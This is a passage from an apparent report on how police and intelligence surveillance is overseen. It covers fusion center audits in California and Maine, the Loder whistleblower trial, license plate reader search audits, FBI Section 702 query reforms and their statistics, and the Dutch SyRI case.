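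GAO therefore asked the police. Its staff held 26 interviews with officials from 55 agencies in California, Michigan, Texas and Virginia.

| What officials said | Interviews, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Officers do not always call when they should | 12 |
| Officers do report encounters | 9 |
| Not all officers are prepared for an encounter | 13 |
| The alert can be hard to spot among other results | 6 |
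| They know of no current FBI outreach | 23 |
| They know of no current FBI reference materials | 24 |
| They would like feedback on how their officers handle encounters | 18 |

The sample is small, GAO did not choose it to represent the country, and the officials were giving their impressions of what other officers do. We can't use their answers to estimate a national rate of missed calls, but they give reason to doubt that the rate is low.

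The FBI once had a better method. A unit in the screening center sampled alerts, checked which ones had led to a phone call, and contacted the departments that had not called. It also praised officers who had. The unit closed about five years before the audit, partly for lack of resources. When GAO asked about it, the officials it interviewed knew of nobody who could explain in detail how it had worked. The unit had provided much the same feedback that officials in 18 interviews said they wanted.

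Outreach was just as limited. The screening center held 43 events for local police in six years. Fifteen were for fusion centers, and 11 of those took place in 2020. In 11 interviews, officials said that a short video or a one-page guide would be ideal for their officers. They did not know that the FBI already had both on a secure website.

GAO warned that an officer who does not understand a watchlist alert may ignore it, or may overreact and arrest someone improperly. The FBI could compare alerts with its phone records to find calls that officers failed to make, but it might never learn of an improper arrest. The audit did not measure how often such arrests happen. Federal guidance on the watchlist, last updated in 2023, does not specifically apply to state and local police.

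The FBI agreed to seek information on how consistently police report encounters, to write a communication plan with measurable goals, and to start checking whether states train officers on watchlist rules.

### California's audit

Some state legislators have acted without waiting for federal oversight. Lawmakers and activists had already tried to scale back or close centers in Texas, Massachusetts and Maine when California state senator Sabrina Cervantes requested an audit of her state's centers in February 2026. Her letter, included in the California Legislature's *Request for an Audit of Fusion Centers in California* (2026), relies on the 2012 investigation for its account of federal failures. Its passages on the 2020 protests follow the Brennan Center's study almost word for word, so the letter does not independently confirm either source.

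In the letter, Cervantes alleged that ICE had informally asked the Orange County center for help finding immigrants' vehicles, although California law restricts police cooperation with immigration enforcement. Cervantes also wrote that legislative staff had repeatedly sought information about the centers, through formal inquiries and public-records requests, and received nothing.

A joint legislative committee approved the audit in March by nine votes to one, with four members not voting. No Republican supported it. Assembly member Carl DeMaio called it "a political witch hunt" and argued that the country needed its fusion centers during the war with Iran, as reported in CalMatters' *After immigration arrests, California lawmakers wonder* (2026). Mike German, a former FBI agent who co-wrote the Brennan Center's study, answered that a time of danger is exactly when a state should find out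 whether its centers can identify real threats. No one from the centers spoke against the audit.

Cervantes told the committee that 13 years had passed since the last federal audit. That overstated the gap, because GAO had done later audits. Those audits, however, dealt mainly with money, overlap and management, and did not repeat the subcommittee's review of the reports.

The California State Auditor's *California Fusion Centers* (2026) sets out what the audit will cover. The auditor will examine the State Threat Assessment Center, which is the state's main fusion center, and two local ones. California has five local centers, so three will escape direct examination. The work includes:

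- who decides which agencies and staff may take part, including federal agencies, the National Guard and private companies;
- whether the centers share information lawfully, especially with federal immigration authorities;
- how they check information before sharing it, and what they do when it turns out to be wrong;
- how they screen users and respond to leaks;
- who pays for them, and whether they meet their own measures of performance.

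The third item would cover the kind of bulletin that the DHS review did not. The last could address whether a center is worth having for reasons other than terrorism, a question the Senate investigators left aside.

Cervantes had also asked for reports on possible violations over the past ten years and a description of any discipline that followed. The auditor's scope does not list either separately, though a review of compliance could uncover both. Several of the tasks include the qualification "to the extent possible", which probably matters most for federal staff, since a state auditor has little power to make a federal agency share its files. In June 2026 the auditor still listed the report as forthcoming.

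## Self-audits, whistleblowers and leaked files at fusion centers

California's audit is still pending, but Maine's fusion center has been scrutinized in three ways since 2019. It has audited its own records, a state trooper has accused it in federal court of keeping illegal files, and hackers have exposed its documents. All three concern the same office in roughly the same years, so their results are unusually easy to compare.

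The Maine State Police run the small Maine Information and Analysis Center (MIAC) with the state's emergency management agency under a 2006 governor's order. In July 2020 it had six full-time positions, ten part-time ones and four managers, according to *MIAC Shadow Report* by Cushing, LeComte and colleagues (2022), who want the center closed. In 2025 staff made 1,353 entries in the center's computer system and sent out 502 bulletins, 137 of which they had written themselves, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

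### The first self-audit

The Maine Information and Analysis Center's first audit covers the last four months of 2019. Three people carried it out over two days in March 2020: the center's director, Lieutenant Michael Johnston; its compliance officer, Sergeant Mathew Casavant; and its privacy officer, Christopher Parr, who was also a lawyer for the state police. According to the center's *Privacy Audit Report* (2020), they used a random-number website to pick 3 percent of the entries in the "activity report," the database where staff log their work, and added every suspicious activity report that the center had entered in eGuardian, the FBI's system. At 2025's volume of entries, 3 percent would be about 40 records a year.

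The team filled in a form with 21 questions for each record. Did the record fit the center's mission? Did it include personal details without need, or use vague labels such as "extremist"? If it concerned protest or other protected speech, was there a compelling reason to create it? These are sensible questions, but the team had also adopted some presumptions to guide its answers:

- Conclusions in records written by a police agency rest on facts.
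- No law currently requires the center to purge any of the records.
- The compliance officer reviews and approves every activity report entry at least weekly.

The form included a question about whether a record's conclusions were "factually-based", but the team had already presumed that they were. The presumption about weekly reviews was about Casavant's own work, so he was helping to audit entries he had approved.

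The team found no evidence that the center had departed from its privacy policy. Some records involved protected speech or assembly, but the auditors judged this "incidental" to the possible crime or suspicious activity. That judgment appears in identical wording on five consecutive forms. It may have been right every time, but outsiders can't check because the forms don't describe the incidents.

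### What the advisory board members changed

Members of the center's advisory board later joined the audits. The state police appoint the board in consultation with the head of the emergency management agency, according to McQuade, in *Testimony of Brendan McQuade*. (Brendan McQuade is a criminologist at the University of Southern Maine and a co-author of the shadow report.)

| Period audited | Center staff on the team | Others on the team |
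|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | Director, compliance officer | Privacy officer |
| July–December 2022 | Director, deputy director (also compliance officer) | Privacy officer, two board members |
| January–June 2025 | Director, deputy director (also compliance officer) | Privacy officer, board chair, one board member |
| July–December 2025 | Director, deputy director (also compliance officer) | Privacy officer, two board members, one of them a former director |

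The privacy officer on the later teams was an assistant attorney general. Casavant, the compliance officer in 2019, was the director by 2025.

The larger teams discussed more than the first one had. In the Maine Information and Analysis Center's *Privacy/Civil Liberties/Civil Rights Audit Report* for late 2022, the auditors recommended that analysts leave out their opinions of a person's mental health unless there was evidence of a direct link to crime or a threat to public safety. They also wanted to audit the center's annual threat assessment for the state. The report does not identify who raised each point, but it credits the board members with "valuable feedback".

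The way auditors choose records changed too. Team members now pick some entries themselves and a randomizer picks others, according to *Testimony of Major Tyler Stevenson*. Stevenson, a state police major, is the former director who sat on the team for late 2025. The new method is an improvement, but only if someone on the team is skeptical enough to look for rare but serious violations, which a small random sample will usually miss.

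The forms now include a one-line public summary of each record, such as a tip about a suspicious vehicle. They no longer include a question about whether a record's conclusions are factual, but the team still generally presumes that police conclusions are.

By 2025, much of the recorded discussion was about wording. In the audit for the first half of the year, the Maine Information and Analysis Center's auditors debated whether "he" and "she" count as demographic descriptors, and whether staff should copy a standard email signature into the database. They left the first four evaluation forms blank because the cases dated from 2024. The center's report for the second half lists the same five discussion points almost word for word, so either the board had not settled them or someone had copied the text.

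None of the four audits in the table found a violation of the privacy policy, and the center may well have followed it in the records the auditors read. Such audits can catch an unlabeled opinion, a missing approval or an unnecessary name, and correcting those faults protects people. But the auditors compare records with the center's own policy and interpretation of the law, so they are unlikely to discover that either is wrong.

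### George Loder's allegations

The auditors signed their first report in May 2020. That month George Loder, a state trooper, sued the state police over the center's records. Loder had worked on an FBI counterterrorism task force until his supervisors, including Johnston, recalled him in 2018. Johnston later directed the center and helped audit it.

Loder alleged that the center kept information on gun buyers, people protesting a power line, and staff at a summer camp for Israeli and Arab teenagers. He said his supervisors punished him for objecting and for refusing to share details of his FBI work.

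The center's former supervisor, Scott Ireland, testified that it had sometimes collected information about people engaged in lawful behavior but denied that this was illegal, the Bangor Daily News (2022) reported. Public Safety Commissioner Michael Sauschuck had similarly told state legislators that "we're not spying on people," according to WGAN's *Law enforcement official*.

Testimony at the trial showed that the summer camp had asked the center to run background checks on its counselors, and that the center kept their names and birth dates afterward. The center also kept the name and social media details of someone who had spoken about the power line at a public hearing and was not suspected of any crime. Parr, the privacy officer, told the court that he was unfamiliar with the detailed contents of the activity report. He had been surprised by the entry on the hearing speaker when it was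 released through a public-records request.

### What the jury decided

In December 2022 the jury found that the state police had retaliated against Loder in violation of Maine's Whistleblowers' Protection Act, and awarded him $300,000. The supervisors had argued that he raised his concerns only after they told him about the transfer, the Bangor Daily News reported. They said they had later refused him a detective job because they doubted his credibility.

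According to Cushing and colleagues, only Loder's employment claims reached the jury because the court had already dismissed the claims about surveillance and data retention without ruling on their substance. The verdict therefore did not establish that the center's records were illegal. Loder's lawyer nevertheless told jurors that the case was, at its core, about the privacy of Maine's citizens. The state's lawyer replied that whether fusion centers are good policy was a question for legislators.

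### A "record management system"

The state police defended keeping the records by arguing that 28 CFR Part 23, which requires reasonable suspicion and five-year reviews, did not apply. They said the activity report was a record management system, not a criminal intelligence database.

The argument is plausible for an ordinary office log, since any agency needs a record of the requests it has answered. It is weaker for the activity report, which staff could search by name and never purged, because such a log can serve as an intelligence file whatever its managers call it.

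The governor's order that created the center required it to follow the federal privacy rules. But McQuade notes that the state police attorney decided, sometime before 2017, that the rules did not apply. At trial, the attorney said he had consulted the center's leaders before reaching that view, and the leaders said they had relied on the attorney. The testimony did not make clear whether anyone had sought outside legal advice.

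The auditors presumed that no law required the center to purge its records, which was the point in dispute. So even if they had checked every entry instead of 3 percent, they would have found no violation for keeping an entry too long.

After the verdict, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Scott, then the highest-ranking officer in the state police, promised an outside review. According to Maine Public's *After illegal spying allegations, Maine State Police to seek outside review*, the reviewers would determine whether Part 23 applied. Even if it did not, they would look for information that the center should not have entered or should not keep indefinitely.

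The state police had not yet chosen a reviewer or a date. The main text of the Maine Information and Analysis Center's *Annual Report 2023* does not mention the review, nor does the main text of the 2025 edition. In February 2025, Stevenson gave legislators a list of the center's transparency efforts that included privacy training by DHS and posting audits online, but no outside review. If one took place, the center did not report the result on these occasions.

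### The BlueLeaks files

In June 2020, a month after Loder sued, the group Distributed Denial of Secrets published an archive of hacked police files under the name BlueLeaks. It contained more than a million files from across the country, according to the Bangor Daily News (2023). Cushing and colleagues put its size at 269 gigabytes, including 5 from the Maine center.

The leak let outsiders read bulletins without relying on the center to release them. During the racial justice protests of 2020, the center warned officers to watch for paid protesters and for bricks supposedly left for rioters to throw. According to the shadow report, the warnings drew on FBI documents that cited unreliable social media posts and an obviously satirical website. The center's 2019 audit form included a question about whether a record had a reliability rating for its sources, so an auditor who read these bulletins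 might have noticed the problem. But the auditors also presumed that conclusions from police agencies, which would have included the FBI, were factual.

Cushing and colleagues found that the center dealt mainly with property crime, drug use, mental illness and homelessness. At least 89 of the leaked bulletins concerned people with suicidal feelings, mental illness, disabilities or chronic illness. In one case, the center warned that a wanted man might try to provoke officers into killing him. The state police sent a tactical team to his mother's home at 2 a.m., and he fatally shot himself during the confrontation. A privacy auditor might well have approved that bulletin because the warning was relevant to officers' safety. The audit form has no question about what officers did with the information.

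The researchers also compared leaked bulletins with the center's privacy policy, which commits it to respecting legal protections for children and for people in mental health treatment. McQuade told legislators about two apparent violations. A 2018 bulletin mentioned that a person with "possible mental health concerns" had gone to a hospital for evaluation. A 2019 bulletin was a request for help finding a girl who had run away from a named mental health crisis unit. Police had good reason to look for the girl, but they could probably have done so without telling every recipient about her treatment.

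McQuade argued that the audits miss such documents because the auditors read a random selection. These two documents show that the center's ordinary review before release let through details that its policy was supposed to protect. They do not prove his point about the audits, because both date from before September 2019, when the first audit period began.

The shadow report makes a stronger criticism of what the audits cover. Its authors found signs that the center subscribed to a commercial data broker, and that it had received a request to help analyze data extracted from cellphones. An audit of individual records does not reveal how much information the staff can search, or whether they should have access to it. (The authors go too far when they write that the audits consider only bulletins, because the first one sampled the activity report.)

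The leak itself invaded people's privacy. The Bangor Daily News reported that the files included details of pending investigations, the names of suspects who may never have faced charges, and information identifying victims of abuse and overdoses. These people had no say in the release, and nobody can reliably delete every copy. An independent auditor with access to the same bulletins could have described the weak sourcing and counted the medical details without publishing anyone's name.

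### What the legislature did

State representative Charlotte Warren first proposed legislation against the center in 2015. She told The Intercept (2021) that the lawsuit and the leak had made the issue more urgent. In June 2021, the Maine House passed a bill to close the center by 88 votes to 54, according to EFF, a digital rights group that supported the bill. The Senate rejected it by 29 to 6, the Bangor Daily News (2021) reported, and the governor's administration also opposed closure.

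Another attempt in 2023 failed despite support from the Democratic speaker of the House and the Republican minority leader, Billy Bob Faulkingham. Faulkingham was worried about a similar center in Missouri that had linked supporters of the presidential candidate Ron Paul to the militia movement.

Legislators did pass a weaker measure in 2021, which requires the center to report each year on the kinds of cases it handles and to attach its two latest privacy audits. Cushing and colleagues call this the first law in the country to make a fusion center report to legislators. The Maine Information and Analysis Center reported receiving 224 requests for information, 90 requests for license-plate data and 205 tips in 2025. It acknowledged that tips may rest on less than reasonable suspicion. The report's main text doesn't give the number of entries that concern protests or the number the center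 has deleted, so legislators can't use it to assess Loder's main complaint.

Supporters of tighter oversight then proposed a permanent auditor in the attorney general's office. Under the 2023 bill's text, published by the Maine Legislature, the auditor would have had to decide whether the center complied with Part 23, which the promised outside review was supposed to do. The state police opposed parts of the bill, including a provision that would have made information the center shared with private companies a public record. *Testimony of Lieutenant Tyler Stevenson* argued that partners would stop sharing information if they could not trust the center to protect it.

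That bill passed both chambers but died in 2024 without funding. Its sponsor, Grayson Lookner, tried again in 2025 with a version that would have cost $118,762 in its first year, according to the Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2025). The Maine Sheriffs Association argued that an auditor would duplicate the privacy officer's work, the Bangor Daily News (2025) reported, and the state police agreed that the jobs overlapped.

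The tasks overlap, but the privacy officer also helps the center with its daily work and sits on its board and its audit team. A separate auditor would be more independent, but not fully, because the attorney general's office defended the state police against Loder. McQuade supported the 2025 bill as an outside check. Two years earlier, he had declined to take a side because he feared an auditor might legalize the center's abuses instead of ending them.

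Both chambers passed the new bill in June 2025 and then carried it over to the next session (FastDemocracy, *HP 273, An Act To Increase The Transparency And Accountability*, 2025). It died in the Senate when the legislature adjourned on April 29, 2026 (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*).

### What speaking up cost Loder

Loder was reassigned to a desk job two hours from home, according to his account in Insurance Journal (2022). After the state police refused him the detective job, he accepted a demotion to trooper and returned to patrol. He retired in March 2022, nine months before the verdict and about four years after the dispute began. In court, the state police questioned his credibility, and their lawyer told the jury that no witness had backed up his concerns.

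The $300,000 award may make supervisors more careful about punishing the next person who objects, but it may not persuade that person to come forward, since Loder spent years in litigation and lost the work he wanted to do. The verdict also did not require the center to delete anything. In both 2025 reports, the center's auditors still presumed that no law required it to purge the records they were checking.

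## Search logs of police and intelligence databases

The audits in Maine covered records the center's staff had written. If an officer looks someone up and writes nothing, the only trace may be in the search log, which records searches of the database. A typical entry includes the user's account, the time, the name or license plate searched, and a reason the user typed or picked from a menu.

The log is good evidence that an account ran a search, but it usually leaves out three important facts. An auditor can't tell from the entry whether the stated reason was true. An officer who types "investigation" may be looking up a former girlfriend. Quinlan (2026), in *New York police agencies are searching Flock data to aid immigration enforcement*, lists four states where officers reportedly used license plate data to spy on romantic interests or for other improper purposes. If the officer ran the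 search as a favor, the entry may not name the person who asked for it. The entry also doesn't show what the officer did with the results, such as opening a case or telling someone a car's location.

### Shelton, San Francisco and Chico

License plate readers are cameras that record the plate, place and time of each passing car. Police departments can share this data through a network, such as the one run by the company Flock, so that an officer in one state can search data from cameras in another. In 2026 several departments checked who had been searching their data.

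Police in Shelton, Washington, reviewed about 2.67 million log entries from April 2025 to July 28, 2026. For some or all of those 16 months, the department's settings had shared its data nationwide. According to KIRO 7's *Shelton police audit finds hundreds of outside-agency searches tied to immigration* (2026), the police found 943 searches by outside agencies with a "strong immigration-related connection". The stated reasons included references to ICE, deportation, the Border Patrol and human smuggling. Another 1,952 entries named an immigration agency or Homeland Security Investigations, a federal unit that also investigates other crimes. The police said they could not determine the purpose of those searches from the log alone. They attributed none of the immigration searches to their own staff and have since ended nationwide sharing.

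The 943 searches were about one in every 2,800 searches. Some may have been part of ordinary criminal investigations, since human smuggling is a crime. The count may also leave out searches for which the officer gave a vaguer reason. The review shows most clearly that a single setting, which shared Shelton's cameras with the whole country, let outside officers search them without asking anyone in Shelton.

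California bars police from giving license-plate data to out-of-state agencies. On June 17, 2026, San Francisco police released an audit of the Flock cameras they had used since 2024. The audit found 299 improper searches by federal and out-of-state agencies over one year, according to Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros (2026) in *Feds 'improperly' accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds*. Police Chief Derrick Lew told the police commission that the cameras had been helpful but had "also caused immediate concern". He said immigration agencies had not searched the data directly. His statement does not rule out that another agency searched it for them or passed on what it found.

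Before the audit, the San Francisco Standard reported in September 2025 that out-of-state agencies had accessed the city's data 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025. The audit's lower count of 299 may mean that the department had closed most of the access, but the two counts may cover overlapping periods and different kinds of search. Either way, some improper searches took place despite a state law and a public scandal.

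Police in Chico, California, said in a 19-page report released on September 18, 2026, that federal immigration authorities had used the city's plate readers as recently as that summer, according to American Community Media's *Chico PD Confirms ICE Access, Data Loss in New Report* (2026). The police also confirmed a loss of data.

### New York: two searches for the same plate

All three of those departments examined their own networks. The New York analysis came from outside researchers at the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and LatinoJustice PRLDEF, a civil rights group. They used logs from a website that collects them through public-records requests, and published their findings in August 2026.

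In some entries, police explicitly cited immigration enforcement. Quinlan reports that New York police gave "Immigration (civil/administrative)" as the reason for searching the plates of drivers not suspected of any crime. As recently as July, police in at least two towns entered "ICE" or "Wanted by ICE".

The researchers then looked for plates that more than one agency had searched. On March 24, 2025, someone at the New York State Fusion Center searched for a plate and gave the reason as "SWB 25-03-01 DHS Agent". The researchers took "SWB" to mean the southwest border. An hour later, a state police officer searched for the same plate and entered only "Investigation". On June 1, a Border Patrol agent searched for another plate. Police in Lancaster, New York, searched for it later that day and again two days later, when the officer entered "inv." as the reason. A week after that, an officer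 in nearby Cheektowaga searched for it twice, and one of the stated reasons was "Wanted by ICE".

ICE and Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, do not have direct access to Flock's data, according to Quinlan, so they depend on local police who do. (The Border Patrol agent's search in June 2025 suggests that this was not always so, or that the agent had another route.)

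Eleni Manis, who co-wrote the research, said New York police "appear to be hiding these searches". The Lancaster case supports her claim fairly well, because a later entry for the same plate names ICE. The state police case is weaker, since two agencies can search for the same car while working on the same crime. An officer may also type "investigation" as the reason for every search. Manis said she cared less about whether officers had hidden their reasons on purpose than about how often they searched on ICE's behalf. She said nobody can count those searches because officers don't have to document them.

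Her method can still expose vague or false reasons, which Shelton's could not, because it matches entries by plate instead of sorting them by stated reason. It works only if the agency that wanted the information also left an entry.

### How many searches an auditor must check

An auditor who can't read a whole log may take a random sample. Suppose 0.5 percent of searches are improper. Each search drawn at random then has a 99.5 percent chance of being proper, and the chance that all 50 in a sample are proper is 0.995 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 78 percent. The sample therefore has only a 22 percent chance of including an improper search. In general, for an improper share p and a sample of n searches:

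chance of drawing at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 600 raises the chance to 95 percent. For Maine's sample of about 40 entries a year, it would be about 18 percent.

These figures apply only if the auditor recognizes every improper search they review. If most false reasons look ordinary, the auditor needs a far larger sample. The last column of this table is calculated for an auditor who recognizes one improper search in ten.

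| Searches sampled | Chance of finding one if the auditor recognizes all | Chance if the auditor recognizes one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 2% |
| 600 | 95% | 26% |
| 6,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

If every false reason is plausible, an auditor who sees only the typed reasons will not detect any false ones, however large the sample. Checking 50 searches against case files could then reveal more than reading 6,000 log entries.

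A clean sample can also miss many improper searches. If an auditor finds nothing wrong in 600 randomly chosen searches, the improper share is probably below 0.5 percent, but in a log as long as Shelton's, that could still mean more than 13,000 improper searches. Shelton's police found 943, and a random sample of 600 would have had only a 19 percent chance of including any of them. A computer can check the reason field of every entry in seconds, which is a much better way to find searches with an incriminating label. Random samples are more useful for the remaining entries.

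### FBI searches for Americans

The longest public record of an agency trying to control its own searches comes from the FBI. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US phone and internet companies, without a separate court order for each target. If a target writes to an American, the government gets that message too. FBI staff may then search their share of the collection for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. (The rules for "Americans" here also cover permanent residents and many US organizations.)

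Each search must be meant to find foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts suggesting that it will, and be narrow enough to avoid retrieving much else. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check samples of the searches, or in some periods all of them, and report violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that Justice Department lawyers began to find more and more improper searches around 2016, many by staff who misunderstood the standard. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Part of the problem was that the FBI, unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency, did not make its staff write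 down why a search for an American was justified, so reviewers had little to check.

The FBI's first fix failed. From 2019 it required staff to give a reason for each search, but they could pick one from a menu of common scenarios. The court later doubted that this amounted to a written statement of facts. Meanwhile, FBI staff improperly searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

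The changes that followed in 2021 and 2022 went further:

- **Default settings (June and August 2021).** The FBI's two main systems had included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out. Now they left it out unless the user asked for it.
- **Bulk searches (June 2021).** An FBI attorney had to approve any "batch job", which runs many searches under one justification, if it would produce 100 searches or more.
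- **Reasons (fall 2021).** Staff had to type the facts behind a search for an American in their own words before opening the results.
- **Training (2022).** Staff had to complete a new course every year to keep their access.
- **Sensitive searches (March 2022).** The deputy director had to approve searches involving politicians or journalists, among others.

In April 2024 Congress put many of these rules into law and added more. The law required a supervisor or attorney to approve almost every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit each of these searches within 180 days. It also banned most searches that sought only evidence of a crime.

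The counts below come from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI)'s *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The error rate is the share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard.

| Year ending in November | Searches for Americans | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
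| 2023 | 57,094 | |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Under 1% (April 2024 to April 2025) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

### What the inspector general found

In the year after the 2024 law, the department's lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches that FBI staff had labeled as being for Americans. They found that 127 of them, or 1.4 percent, broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard, and most of those were slips: 37 were typing errors, and in 13 the user had left out a filter or searched too broadly. In the other 18, about one in 500 of all the searches reviewed, the user had too few facts to justify looking.

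This is a large improvement, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the department lawyers' judgments rather than examining individual searches itself. It also declined to say that the improvement would last, because it had only one year of evidence.

The complete audit depended on correct labels. If an FBI employee marked a search for an American as a search for a foreigner, the rules on approval and written reasons did not apply, and the search fell outside the audit. To look for such errors, the lawyers randomly sampled 498 searches labeled as being for foreigners. Four were improper, including two mislabeled searches for Americans. Those two are 0.4 percent of the sample, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.4 percent. Reviews of 18 field offices and a headquarters division, covering 10,667 searches, found 64 more mislabeled ones,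 or 0.6 percent. One employee using outdated guidance accounted for 37 of these. When errors cluster like this, an auditor should sample employees as well as searches.

The FBI's count also left out some searches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that an advanced filtering tool in the FBI's main system generated searches that the bureau did not track. Justice Department lawyers linked the tool to an unspecified number of violations.

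### Why the number of searches fell

Official summaries measure the decline from different years. A staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, put it at about 87 percent and judged the reforms to be working, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026). That figure matches the fall from 2023 to 2025. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives a decline of 94 percent from 2022. The decline from 2021 would be 99.7 percent, but that baseline is misleading because batch jobs for a single investigation of foreign hackers produced most of that year's increase.

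The first big drop came mainly from the new default. Before 2021, staff who meant to search other FBI files were often searching Section 702 data without knowing it. The surveillance court compared a three-month period after the change with one earlier in the year and called the new default the "only apparent explanation" for the decline. The change improved control, since most of the searches it removed were probably unintended.

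Changes in counting explain much less of the decline. Starting with its 2022 figures, the FBI counted each search term once, however often staff used it. For this alone to explain the drop from 2021, staff would have had to run each term about 25 times on average. The real average seems far lower. The lawyers' 9,089 searches included repeats, and the FBI counted 5,518 unique terms for a partly overlapping year, which suggests fewer than two searches per term. The method has not changed since 2022, so it can't explain the later falls.

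Batch jobs also distort the totals. If a batch of 50 searches includes one American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. Staff ran 51 approved batch jobs in the spring of 2022 and one in the fall of 2023, so the drop in the count is probably larger than the drop in the number of Americans whose names staff looked up.

It's harder to tell whether staff also gave up useful searches. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they were very worried about this. They blamed the long approval form, repeated questions from auditors and fear of discipline, which some employees called "FISA jail". But none of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant to, and nobody had studied the reasons for the decline. ODNI also credits "individual caution", along with technical and policy controls, with keeping the 2025 figure low.

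According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, about 38 percent of searches returned data in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025. Based on the yearly counts, that is roughly 2,100 searches in each year, even though 1,895 more were run in 2025. Some of the additional searches may have been for court cases, in which prosecutors must look for evidence that could help the defense. Searches for that purpose rose from 113 to 1,081, including repeats. ODNI points out that a search that returns nothing can still be useful if it clears someone.

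These figures start too late to show what the FBI lost between 2021 and 2024. The bureau could find out by asking reviewers to look at closed national security cases in which agents ran no search and judge whether one would have been justified. Until someone does this, the fall to 119,383 is good evidence of better control, but the later fall to 5,518 could reflect both better control and excessive caution.

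### Searching under an expired law

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to act, a deadlock that CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) described as it happened. Collection has continued because the surveillance court approves it a year at a time and last did so in March. The Brennan Center calculates that it can continue until March 17, 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The court approves the search rules along with the collection, so most of them should last as long as the collection does.

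The complete audit is less certain to continue, because the legal duty to check every search for an American ended on April 20, 2026, at the latest. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had urged the department's lawyers to keep checking every search even after the duty ended. The FBI's own audit office could not easily take over the work, since it had more than a dozen vacancies, had lost its assistant director and expected to lose half its remaining workforce when a contract ended in 2026.

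In November the administration's intelligence chiefs and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two leading Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, wanted it restored before the newly elected Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill and reports that the incoming Democratic majority would probably have reformed the program. More than 25 civil liberties groups opposed that plan and asked that a court order be required before any search of Americans' messages. Congress had not settled the matter by November 18.

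### Stopping a search or finding it afterward

The most dependable controls in these cases worked without anyone having to evaluate officers' reasons for searching. Shelton ended nationwide sharing, which closed its cameras to distant agencies regardless of what reason their officers might enter. The FBI's new default also prevented accidental searches without such a review. Neither control stops someone who still has access and intends to misuse it.

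Prior approval can stop an improper search if the approver asks questions. Paul Abbate, the FBI's former deputy director, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had refused several sensitive searches, and witnesses said he had sent others back for narrowing. Nobody can count how many improper searches these refusals prevented, because the FBI keeps no record of rejected requests. The results are clearer for batch jobs, all of which have needed approval since September 2023. Reviewers found tens of thousands of improper searches in batches from 2019 through 2021, and they have found two since the rule began.

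Requiring approval delayed some sensitive requests for weeks or months. The approval process can also fail because someone makes a mistake. In one case, an employee correctly marked seven searches as involving the news media, but the attorney who approved them forgot to say that the deputy director also had to approve them. Requiring a supervisor's approval would not have stopped the New York searches if the officers' supervisors were willing to help ICE.

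Requiring employees to write a reason for each search helps prevent and detect misuse, because it makes honest employees think about the search and gives reviewers something to test. The FBI at first let staff run a search and explain it before opening the results, but some found ways to read the results without giving a reason. Since September 2023, staff have had to write the reason before running the search. One field office requires a written reason and an attorney's approval even for searches about foreigners, and its attorneys said the work was manageable.

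License plate networks could borrow this design by requiring a case number and the name of any agency that asked for the search, so that an auditor could compare the entry with the case file. An officer could still lie, but would have to invent a detail that someone else can check. The FBI's contractors have built a tool that scores a proposed search for risk, and they are exploring machine learning to help staff write their justifications. That help could weaken the check, because a reviewer can infer less about what an employee knew from a well-written reason if software supplied the wording.

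Audits and published logs come too late to protect the person whose data was searched. The New York research appeared 17 months after the fusion center's search for the first plate, long after anyone who wanted the driver's location had obtained it. Audits can still deter future improper searches if employees expect to be caught and punished. Under FBI rules, staff who search negligently lose access until they retrain, and they can lose it permanently for repeated violations. New York officers have less to fear because, as Manis points out, neither federal nor state law regulates the use of plate readers there.

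## Court rulings and data protection orders

Unlike auditors, courts and data protection regulators can order an agency to stop a practice. But they need a law to enforce, and New York has none for license plate readers. European judges and regulators have more law to enforce, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and EU law limits what police may do with personal data.

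### SyRI and its secret risk model

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* describes SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) as a legal instrument that the Dutch government used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies jointly asked the social affairs ministry to run a project, often in a poor neighborhood. A government data office replaced names with codes, linked records of work, taxes, housing, debts and much else, and compared them with a risk model. It then restored the names of people who matched, and ministry analysts decided which of them to report as worth investigating, but nobody told the people they reported.

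According to The Hague District Court, five organizations, including privacy groups and a national council for welfare clients, brought the case together with two individuals. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a government interfere with private life only if the law provides for it and the benefit justifies the intrusion.

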